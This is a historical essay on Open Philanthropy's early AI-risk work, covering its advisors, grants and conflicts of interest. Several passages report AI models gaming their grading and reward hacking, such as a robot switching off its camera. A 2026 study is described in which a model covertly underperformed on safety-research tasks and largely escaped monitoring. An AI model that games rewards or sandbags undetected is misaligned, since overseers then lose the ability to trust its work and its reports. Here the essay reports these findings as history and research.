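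Others disagreed about what experts believed. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked Fellows of the main professional association for AI when superintelligence would arrive, and concluded from their answers that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 people answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never.

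Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about threats. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They added that most people don't ignore climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. Etzioni apologized for quoting a personal insult against Bostrom but maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data.

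The survey doesn't contradict Karnofsky's forecast either. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years should still pick a later date as the most likely one, and superintelligence is more advanced than transformative AI needs to be. The 25 percent who answered "never" are harder to reconcile with his view. They were 20 senior researchers, and he would have learned a lot from asking them why.

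The programmer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the whole subject of AI risk in a talk in Zagreb that October, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He didn't mention Open Philanthropy. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because it was fun to think about and impossible to test. Karnofsky had used the same comparison with MIRI in 2013, but as a compliment. Cegłowski thought clever people were especially likely to talk themselves into such ideas, and that those who had were neglecting the harm people could already do with AI, above all through surveillance. He compared them to atomic scientists so worried about setting fire to the atmosphere that they forgot they were building a bomb.

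His point about testing was good in 2016, when no system was capable enough to show the failures Karnofsky described. His point about present harms applies less well to Karnofsky, who treated misuse as a possible global catastrophe and suggested surveillance as a starting point for policy research. But Karnofsky said that most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI, so anyone who cared mainly about the harms of existing systems would have set different priorities.

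The most careful outside review came from Jeff Kaufman, a programmer involved in effective altruism, who spent most of July 2017 interviewing researchers. Early in the project, he wrote in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) that most machine learning researchers seemed to him to think human-level AI was too far away for anyone to make progress on its safety. This was much less encouraging than the impression Karnofsky got from his 25 conversations. A researcher could easily have told Open Philanthropy that its goals were sensible while privately expecting the work to achieve little.

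In *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), Kaufman was not convinced either way about whether AI risk should be a high priority. The experts he met ranged from those who thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to go well to those who thought it was overwhelmingly likely to go badly. He leaned toward thinking that much of the technical work would be easier later, when there would be better systems to study and less danger of solving the wrong problem. He thought most of the value of working on AI risk at the time was in building up the field, and he favored slow, steady growth. He agreed with Karnofsky about what early funding was good for, but not about how urgent it was.

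### How these judgments look in 2026

AI developers now face a version of the reward problem every day. Companies train their models partly by scoring their answers, and a model can sometimes raise its score without doing what people want. Paul Christiano, whose blog posts Karnofsky had recommended, spoke about this in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia (*'Sock puppets'*, November 2026) reported his concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high", whereas in 2016 Karnofsky had thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely. Gaming a test is much less serious than seizing a reward sensor and fighting off anyone who tries to repair it, but both are possible because a high score can differ from what people want.

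Karnofsky was also right that bad behavior could be hard to notice. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's performance on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work was described as making AI more capable, and about 10 percent when it was described as safety research. The model didn't disclose the drop, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. The gap widened during reinforcement learning. However, the drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so this isn't a clear case of a model chasing reward.

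The old objection to early research turned out to be mostly wrong, because today's leading systems still rely on deep learning and reinforcement learning. Kaufman may also have been right, since researchers can now run experiments like OpenAI's that were impossible in 2017.

Karnofsky's worry that the labs would do the safety work themselves was partly right. They do a lot of it, but outsiders still find important gaps. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. METR's main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out the danger.

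The early federal regulation that Karnofsky feared never arrived in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Karnofsky had opposed regulation in 2016 largely because existing systems posed few risks, a reason that is now much weaker. Delay may now be the greater danger. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

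## The first AI staff and technical advisors, 2014 to 2017

About a dozen people did most of the work that led Open Philanthropy to prioritize AI risk, and most of them also had other work to do. In early 2015 only five of GiveWell's 18 full-time staff worked mainly on Open Philanthropy, according to GiveWell, and none of the five specialized in AI.

### The staff

Karnofsky led the work and, with Cari Tuna, approved the grants. The others were:

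| Person | When they joined, and from where | Work related to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Howie Lempel | On the staff by 2014 | Led the work on global catastrophic risks and reviewed proposals for the first AI grant |
| Nick Beckstead | Contractor in 2014, then employee from December, from the Future of Humanity Institute | Looked into further catastrophic risks, then gave AI a significant part of 2016 |
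| Luke Muehlhauser | 2015, after running MIRI | Studied past and present forecasts of AI |
| Daniel Dewey | Contractor in 2015, then employee by April 2016; had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute | Surveyed the field and ran the AI program |
| Helen Toner | On the staff by April 2016 | Helped run the process for making and publishing grants |

AI was a small part of most of these jobs at first. Karnofsky wrote in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (October 2014) that Lempel was mainly investigating biosecurity and geoengineering, and that AI was among his several less detailed projects. Even in 2016, Beckstead was also helping to choose causes in the life sciences, and Muehlhauser was doing the same in the social sciences.

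Muehlhauser also studied how philanthropists had helped academic fields grow, as Karnofsky mentioned in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). This research was useful to a funder that hoped to build a field of its own.

Toner and Nicole Ross led the work on recommending grants and writing them up. Karnofsky worried that staff would avoid good grants that were hard to defend in public, so the people who proposed a grant wrote an internal case for it. After the grant was approved, other staff "translated" that case for publication, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's essay on hits-based giving. The public page was therefore a summary, usually by someone who hadn't investigated the grant.

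### Dewey's map of the field

In early 2015 staff thought that too few people worked on AI risk to keep a specialist busy. By September they had changed their minds, because interest was growing quickly. GiveWell announced that a contractor had begun to investigate what a funder could do in the field. The contractor was Dewey, who had helped the Future of Life Institute run its grant competition that year and had been a research associate at MIRI. He finished a basic survey of the field, and Open Philanthropy hired him full time.

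In his public talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) began by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution, when new sources of energy reduced wood and other plant fuels to a small share of the energy people used. He suggested that people might similarly one day do most of what they do in the world through AI systems. He divided the dangers of this into two kinds.

*Strategic risks* come from how governments, companies and other powerful groups react to the prospect of transformative AI. They might race to build it, which makes accidents more likely, or start a conflict to stop a rival from getting it first. The winner might use it to benefit itself at everyone else's expense.

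*Misalignment risks* come from systems that don't reliably do what their operators want. Dewey's example was a picture of a panda that someone had altered to fool an image-recognition program. He said this was only a simple illustration of a larger problem, and named two research priorities. *Reward learning* means getting a system to learn what people want by interacting with them, and to act cautiously when it isn't sure. *Reliability* means making sure a system doesn't behave very differently in situations that weren't in its training.

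Work on the two kinds of risk required different people. Universities already had researchers with the skills to work on misalignment, but they lacked professors who could supervise students on these problems, students who wanted to work on them, and workshops where they could meet. Each was hard to get without the others, and Dewey thought a funder could help by paying for all of them at once. For strategic risks, he wanted people who understood AI, geopolitics and the history of technology policy, and he knew of no academic field that trained them. He admitted that Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how to build such a field and was trying various small experiments.

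His strategy was *field building*, which meant increasing the number and quality of people who worked on these problems full time. He thought the arrival of transformative AI was much more likely to go well if experts had already spent years studying it and criticizing each other's work than if it took people by surprise. Open Philanthropy's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* later similarly described its early work as building institutions and supporting the training of experts.

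Dewey also wanted to measure the field's growth, because nobody can run repeated trials of the long-term future to see which grants help. He acknowledged that growth might turn out to be the wrong goal.

One of his main criteria for a project was whether it would be useful if AI as capable as people arrived within about 20 years. He argued that doctoral students met this criterion because they already had many of the necessary skills. A student who started in the autumn of 2017 would usually finish around 2022 or 2023, so the plan made sense if transformative AI arrived in 2036, but much less sense if it arrived in 2022.

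AI researchers disagreed about how hard misalignment would be to fix. Some told Dewey that companies would have to solve it anyway to make their systems useful. Others saw many open problems that nobody knew how to approach, and most held views in between. Dewey thought that if the problems turned out to be easy, having built the field would still be a fairly good outcome. That is true if wasted money is the only downside, but Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that badly chosen research could also make other scientists take the subject less seriously.

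### What the technical advisors did

Karnofsky had a degree in social studies and Beckstead had trained as a philosopher, so they needed other people to judge technical work. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy wouldn't have joined the Future of Life Institute's competition if nontechnical staff had been choosing the winners.

Karnofsky's three main advisors on AI were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He described them as relatively junior but clearly at the cutting edge of their field. Amodei, who had written up the mathematics for the 2011 post, was a research scientist at the Silicon Valley lab of the Chinese company Baidu by August 2015, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley when Open Philanthropy staff interviewed him in May 2015 (*Paul Christiano,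 PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group*, 2015). By March 2017 he was also an advisor, and he and Amodei worked at OpenAI.

The advisors helped Karnofsky list the core open problems behind his 2016 forecast. Amodei judged grant proposals, supplied some of the claims in the 2015 overview of AI risk, and approved the wording of several of its paragraphs. Staff also relied on him to judge the credentials of the signatories of the open letter on AI. Sometimes staff asked an advisor a specific question. In Open Philanthropy's *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015), they asked Steinhardt whether there was any computer security research that seemed unimportant then but might matter once AI was much more capable, and that might take decades to complete.

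The advisors couldn't approve a grant, but they had considerable influence over what Karnofsky and Tuna believed when they approved one.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In May 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he was working with advisors to identify the most important technical problems and hoped to offer substantial funding for work on them. In June, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with John Schulman and Dan Mané. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* calls it a landmark paper.

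The paper is about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that results from the poor design of an AI system. It describes five problems, using a cleaning robot as the main example:

- **Negative side effects:** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and its goal doesn't mention vases.
- **Reward hacking:** The robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
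- **Scalable oversight:** The robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep a lost phone. Its owner can't check every object, so it has to learn the difference from a small amount of feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** The robot should try out different ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** The robot learned to clean a factory floor, and some of its habits are dangerous in an office.

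In the first two problems, the designers have given the robot the wrong goal. In the third, they know how to judge its work, but checking it often would be impractical. In the last two, the goal may be right, but the robot causes harm while it is learning or because its training didn't prepare it for a new place.

A list like this helps a funder because it shows professors what kind of proposal the funder wants, and students can start on small versions of the problems with existing software, using experiments the paper suggests. It also lets people discuss AI safety without first agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible. Dewey's two priorities overlap with much of the list, since reward learning deals mostly with the first three problems and reliability with the last two.

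The list is a limited guide to giving because it leaves out Dewey's strategic risks. A funder who relies on it also has to assume that methods for keeping a robot away from vases will still work on systems far more capable than their designers. And the people who told Karnofsky which problems mattered had also written the best-known statement of those problems, so the paper was not independent support for their advice.

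In 2017 safety researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that addressed scalable oversight. A person rates examples of a system's behavior, and the system learns from the ratings. Dewey called this a very promising direction and linked much of the work to Christiano's ideas. Open Philanthropy wasn't directly involved. Companies later used versions of the method to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

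### Karnofsky's echo-chamber worry

In May 2016 Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. He feared that his closest advisors and the effective altruism community were reinforcing his belief that AI risk was important.

Suppose several advisors make equally large errors, and the correlation between any two advisors' errors is *r*. Averaging the opinions of *n* advisors is then as good as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If *r* is 0.5, six advisors are equivalent to about 1.7 independent advisors, and a hundred are equivalent to slightly less than 2. Asking more friends helps very little if they have all read the same books and talked to each other, and one independent skeptic may help more.

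Karnofsky had explained in the essay on hits-based giving why he didn't think this danger was a decisive objection. If a few projects do most of the good, a funder that misses one of them loses much of the good it could have done. He had chosen his friends partly because they shared his values and his way of reasoning, so refusing their advice would mean losing some of the opinions he valued most.

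He described five precautions. Staff would tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, look for opposing views and the best counterarguments, and try to understand the most important issues themselves. They would also ask how their relationships might be distorting their judgment, and consult colleagues without such ties.

His argument is a good reason to listen to friends, but a weaker reason to let them judge each other's work. A funder can take an idea from a friend and still ask a stranger to evaluate it. In 2016, Karnofsky partly did this by contacting AI researchers he didn't know well, but AI had already become a leading cause by then.

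It was also difficult to consult colleagues without ties because so many of the AI staff came from the same community. Dewey and Muehlhauser had both been connected with MIRI, and Dewey and Beckstead had both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Alexander Berger, who had been more skeptical about AI than Karnofsky in June 2014, was working only on US policy by that October. The group working on AI lost a useful critic when he moved, though there is no evidence that he moved because of his doubts.

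Some advisors also received money from a program that Open Philanthropy supported. The field was so small that advisors and grantees were often the same people. Christiano's project won funding in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, according to Open Philanthropy. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists a recommended grant of $88,050 to Steinhardt for a summer program. Both grants may have been good ones, and it isn't clear that Open Philanthropy's share of the money paid for either.

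### The conflict-of-interest disclosures

The clearest conflict of interest concerned a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It added that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading AI lab and considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. It based this judgment "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", two of whom worked at OpenAI. Staff also consulted other labs and safety organizations, and few informed people in 2017 would have left OpenAI off a list of the best candidates. Still, an outside opinion would have been especially valuable here.

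Critics later pointed out that nothing in the published account suggests that Karnofsky or the two advisors stayed out of the decision. The objection seems fair, because disclosing a relationship to decision-makers is a useful precaution when they aren't part of it, and Karnofsky was both a decision-maker and a party to the relationship. Tuna could have acted as a check on him, but the account doesn't describe her role.

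In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI disclosure, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it worked with. It also edited the essay on hits-based giving to match. Staff may have had good reasons, such as protecting people's privacy, but outsiders could no longer count on learning about conflicts like the one in the OpenAI disclosure.

Karnofsky knew that a funder may not hear criticism even when he wants it. He told Wiblin and Harris that one of the worst qualities in a program officer is being "someone who people won't tell the truth to".

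### What outsiders could check

Karnofsky was unusually clear about which parts of his case for AI depended on private information. In his May 2016 post on the forecast, he went through the main claims and said how a reader might check each one:

| Claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Surveys and trends in computing are compatible with early transformative AI | Search the same published work |
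| Deep learning had made major advances | Read the published results, with technical help |
| Transformative AI is possible in principle | Talk to experts in several subjects |
| A few general methods might be enough to build it | Talk to experts, who would probably agree that the question was open |
| None of the known problems would clearly take decades to solve | Become an expert, or get to know some experts very well |

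The last claim mattered most to his forecast. To accept it, a reader had to believe that the advisors were among the stronger researchers in their fields, had sensible views about what is hard for AI, and knew enough other researchers to notice important results elsewhere. The reader also had to trust them to report accurately which opinions were common and which were their own.

Outsiders could test some of this by reading the advisors' papers and asking other researchers what they thought, as Jeff Kaufman did in 2017. But they couldn't read the list of core problems, the notes from Karnofsky's confidential conversations or the rejected grant proposals.

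The advisors' later careers strongly support Karnofsky's opinion of their ability but don't show that they were impartial. People who go on to run AI companies have their own reasons to think those companies should exist.

### Where they went

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*. Dario Amodei heads the company, and Daniela Amodei, now Karnofsky's wife, is its president. Karnofsky has said he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

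Dewey had left Open Philanthropy by 2021, when it gave him $175,000 to write about AI alignment. His former colleague Beckstead investigated that grant. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022* records another grant of $175,000. Beckstead went on to run the Future Fund, a grantmaker, and then worked on policy at the Center for AI Safety. By February 2025 he was leading the Secure AI Project, which he had recently founded.

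Lempel became the chief executive of 80,000 Hours and later of Effective Ventures UK, both major grantees of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then announced his return as interim head of its work on global catastrophic risks. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in 2021 and became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

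## First grants and independence from GiveWell, 2016 to 2017

By the end of 2016, Karnofsky and Tuna had approved about $11 million in AI grants. In his review of the year, Karnofsky divided them into grants that made room for safety research in universities and "shovel-ready" grants to organizations that already worked on AI risk. These were the main AI grants up to the middle of 2017:

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
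|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | August 2016 | Start a research center led by Stuart Russell |
| MIRI | $500,000 for one year | September 2016 | Support MIRI's research |
| Future of Humanity Institute | About $2 million | 2016 | Support Nick Bostrom's research center at Oxford |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million over four years | Counted in 2016 | Technical safety research |
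| OpenAI | $30 million over three years | March 2017 | General support, with a board seat for Karnofsky |

Karnofsky counted a grant as soon as he and Tuna had approved it, and the paperwork often took months. He therefore included the Montreal grant in 2016, although Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) dates it to July 2017. Two-thirds of the money went to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and the rest went to two professors at McGill University.

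### Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its founding grant on 29 August. Staff had discussed supporting Russell's work several times, and after AI became a priority that spring, they began to discuss funding a whole center. Russell recruited three colleagues at Berkeley and four professors at Cornell and the University of Michigan. Their likely topics included *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns what people want by observing what they do, and how to give a system goals that people can't fully define, such as health.

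Open Philanthropy expected the center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build careers in it. It also expected a well-funded center at a major university to help establish the subject as a normal part of AI research. Staff knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than Russell.

They also had the impression that philanthropists who succeeded in building new fields had very often funded academic centers. But at the June 2017 event that GiveWell transcribed, Karnofsky said that the successful funders had usually paid for everything that might work, so nobody could tell what had made the field grow. Such funders would have paid for centers whether or not centers helped, so the pattern is weaker evidence for funding centers than it seems.

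Russell thought the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had some money from the Future of Life Institute, a US defense research agency and a British trust but had already committed most of it. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. Staff chose not to wait for the foundation's decision, since it was many months away and few applicants won those grants.

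With the grant, they recorded a forecast of a 50 percent chance that in two years the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation that at least one of their technical advisors considered reasonably good. The grant provided only about $1.1 million a year, so the spending target depended partly on other donors. The judgment of its reputation again depended on the advisors. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with about $12 million over five more years.

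### How Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI

MIRI (2016) announced on 6 September that Open Philanthropy had given it $500,000, the largest grant MIRI had received so far. Four years earlier, Karnofsky had advised people not to donate to MIRI. He still had strong doubts about its research, and Open Philanthropy published them at length along with its reasons for giving.

Nick Beckstead led the investigation. MIRI sent him five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. Beckstead and his colleagues had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, because they wanted to know what another new researcher might contribute. They also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who would be one of the reviewers.

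All five papers belonged to MIRI's *Agent Foundations* agenda, a highly theoretical program on how to design reliable AI systems. Four were about *logical uncertainty*, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, the trillionth digit of pi is a fixed number, but someone who can't compute it might reasonably give each possible digit a 10 percent chance. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about programs similar to itself.

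Four papers each received reviews from two of the four technical advisors (Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt). Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, *logical induction*, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Daniel Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. Finally, the staff and advisors met for a full day to compare their impressions.

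Most of the reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The paper on self-reasoning was the exception. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Staff compared the five pieces, taken together, to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This was a serious criticism, since Karnofsky had made AI a top priority largely because of that scenario. But some advisors thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

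MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their reaction was almost no evidence about its progress. But any researcher could make the same prediction, and staff found no better way to judge the papers. The prediction is also a weaker answer to the doubts about relevance, because Dewey had studied those for much longer.

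### Why MIRI got $500,000

Open Philanthropy staff thought they could defend granting MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. The higher amount would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Staff chose a figure they thought would accurately signal their attitude, and it came to about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget.

They gave several reasons for making a grant at all. They might have misjudged the research, and if it was better than they thought, few traditional funders would support it. MIRI added to the small number of people working on AI safety and took an unusual approach, expecting standard safety methods to fail. It had also begun a second research program, closer to ordinary machine learning. It had written about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed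 that MIRI deserved some money for that.

Staff had reservations about more than MIRI's research. They believed that its undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. They also reported some unprofessional behavior by MIRI's employees. MIRI had little contact with universities, and only one recent hire had much practical experience with machine learning.

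In 2012 Karnofsky had argued that donors shouldn't support an organization just because nobody else worked on its cause. In 2016 the shortage of other organizations was one of his reasons for supporting MIRI. The two positions are compatible, because he now had other reasons too, and a funder with billions of dollars can afford a modest grant in case its assessment is wrong. But the grant shows that he had come to place much more value on having anyone work on the problem.

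Staff said they would probably renew the grant after a year, but after two years they would probably want a stronger case for the research or some other new achievement. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years. This was $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had decided against in 2016.

### AI's share of the money

Open Philanthropy recommended over $100 million in grants in 2016, up from under $20 million in 2015. AI therefore received at most about 11 percent of the total, and a single biosecurity grant of $16 million was larger than all the AI grants combined. The next year was very different, as Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, reported:

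| Cause | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $11 million | $40 million |
| Biosecurity | $21 million | $15 million |
| Criminal justice reform | $20 million | $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | $15 million | $20 million |

(These figures are approximate. The yearly totals also leave out grants to GiveWell's top charities.)

A $30 million grant to OpenAI took AI from the smallest of the four causes in 2016 to the largest in 2017. Without it, AI would have received about $10 million and been the smallest again. Karnofsky had expected each cause to get roughly what it got in 2016, though he warned that he couldn't predict which opportunities would come up.

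### The review after a year

Karnofsky had promised to reconsider the commitment to AI after about a year. In his annual review, he wrote that staff felt much better informed about AI than a year earlier and had a clearer idea of what they might fund. They had met more people in the field and developed a process for making technical grants. He reported no failures in the AI program, only a lack of tangible impact so far.

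Senior staff would continue to work on AI, Dewey full time and Karnofsky, Beckstead and Helen Toner for part of their time. Karnofsky didn't say how many hours they had spent on it.

Dewey revisited the original case in his 2017 talk. He still saw more than a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, and he kept that date fixed so that the forecast wouldn't always be 20 years away. He had thought many other funders might enter the field, but he hadn't seen that happen. He had also become more optimistic about tractability, because it had been easier than expected to find research that both AI researchers and Open Philanthropy considered worthwhile. Some of this agreement may have come from the researchers' interest in new funding.

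The review wasn't a demanding test, because Karnofsky hadn't said in advance what would make him reduce the commitment, and the people assessing the program were also running it. Staff finished a more detailed internal review of the AI grants in 2017 and said they might publish a summary.

At a May 2017 event in New York, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy had begun by paying leading professors to devote part of their labs to AI safety (GiveWell 2017, transcript). It had also held a workshop for current and potential grantees. It planned to bring in younger researchers next, and hoped to offer fellowships to doctoral students that autumn.

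### Why Open Philanthropy left GiveWell

A grant to MIRI despite strong doubts about its research would have made little sense as a GiveWell recommendation, because GiveWell still recommended proven programs to both small and large donors. Open Philanthropy made debatable bets on behalf of a few very rich donors.

In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy wouldn't have chosen to merge if they had first met that year. By 2016, most staff worked almost entirely for one or the other. Some people who knew GiveWell misunderstood what kinds of projects Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. Karnofsky worried that its more controversial work might damage GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and relatively uncontroversial.

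GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had hoped to separate by the end of 2016, but the legal work took longer. Open Philanthropy's staff and assets would move to a new company, the Open Philanthropy Project LLC. Three members of GiveWell's board, Tuna, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had a conflict of interest because they were going to help run the company. According to GiveWell, the other board members handled the sale without them, hired a lawyer and a valuation firm, and unanimously approved the sale on 25 April 2017. The company paid $2.65 million for the assets, which included intellectual property, and the separation took effect on 1 June.

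Fifteen employees moved to the new company, including Karnofsky, who stepped down as co-executive director of GiveWell. Hassenfeld became its sole executive director. The new company's board consisted of Moskovitz, Tuna, Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger.

The day-to-day work changed very little. Karnofsky and Tuna stayed on GiveWell's board. Hassenfeld continued to spend 10 to 20 percent of his time on Open Philanthropy, and about nine other GiveWell employees also did some work for it. The two organizations still shared an office, under a lease that ran until March 2019. Good Ventures planned to remain a major supporter of GiveWell and its charities.

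Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company instead of a charity so that its staff could work on a wider range of projects. Before the split, they had occasionally recommended investments, such as one in the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods. Karnofsky could now also imagine recommending political contributions, for example to candidates for district attorney who favored criminal justice reform. The company's staff recommended grants rather than making them, and Good Ventures or another charitable fund usually paid.

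Under the new structure, donors could no longer take a tax deduction for money that covered the company's own expenses. The company also didn't have to file the public tax forms that charities file, so outsiders had one less way to find out how it spent its operating budget.

### The end of detailed explanations for every grant

Open Philanthropy had already begun to publish less. According to its website, it wrote in depth about most of its grants until September 2016. That month, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that the organization would no longer do this by default. It would still describe many grants in detail and list nearly all the others in a public database with the date, amount and recipient. In rare cases it might delay listing a grant, for instance if opponents could use the information against the grantee.

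Karnofsky thought GiveWell had to explain its recommendations almost completely because it asked the public to follow them. Open Philanthropy's main job was to give well, and explaining its decisions was taking more effort. For example, he had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about AI, and other people had spent time on them too, but the posts still gave only a broad outline of his reasons. He also had to write about AI very carefully, because some readers might think Open Philanthropy was against technology and others might think it was obsessed with it.

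Karnofsky also wrote in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* that his biggest surprise was how little benefit publishing had brought. General readers rarely offered useful criticism because they couldn't see the full case, so he relied mostly on people who knew each subject well.

This reasoning makes sense for many grants, but it can reinforce itself. Readers who see only part of a case can't criticize it well, and if staff respond to weak criticism by publishing less, the criticism will get even worse. The alternative was also weaker for AI than for most causes, because many of the people who knew the subject well were advisors or possible grantees.

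In 2014, "open" had meant both open to many causes and open about the work. Karnofsky now preferred "openness" to "transparency", which he thought implied sharing almost everything. Open Philanthropy still published more than other foundations he knew of, including a long account of the MIRI grant. He had also hoped to make philanthropy in general more open, but in New York he said he hadn't seen other foundations move in that direction.

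### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

In 2024 Open Philanthropy started its first large fund with other donors, and together they committed $125 million to reducing lead poisoning (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, mostly for global health. By December 2025, when GiveWell last updated its description of the relationship (GiveWell, 2017), GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had separate staff, finances and boards.

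Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that many people thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same, and that the early "radical transparency didn't scale well." The organization also turned its programs, including the one on AI, into funds that other large donors can join.
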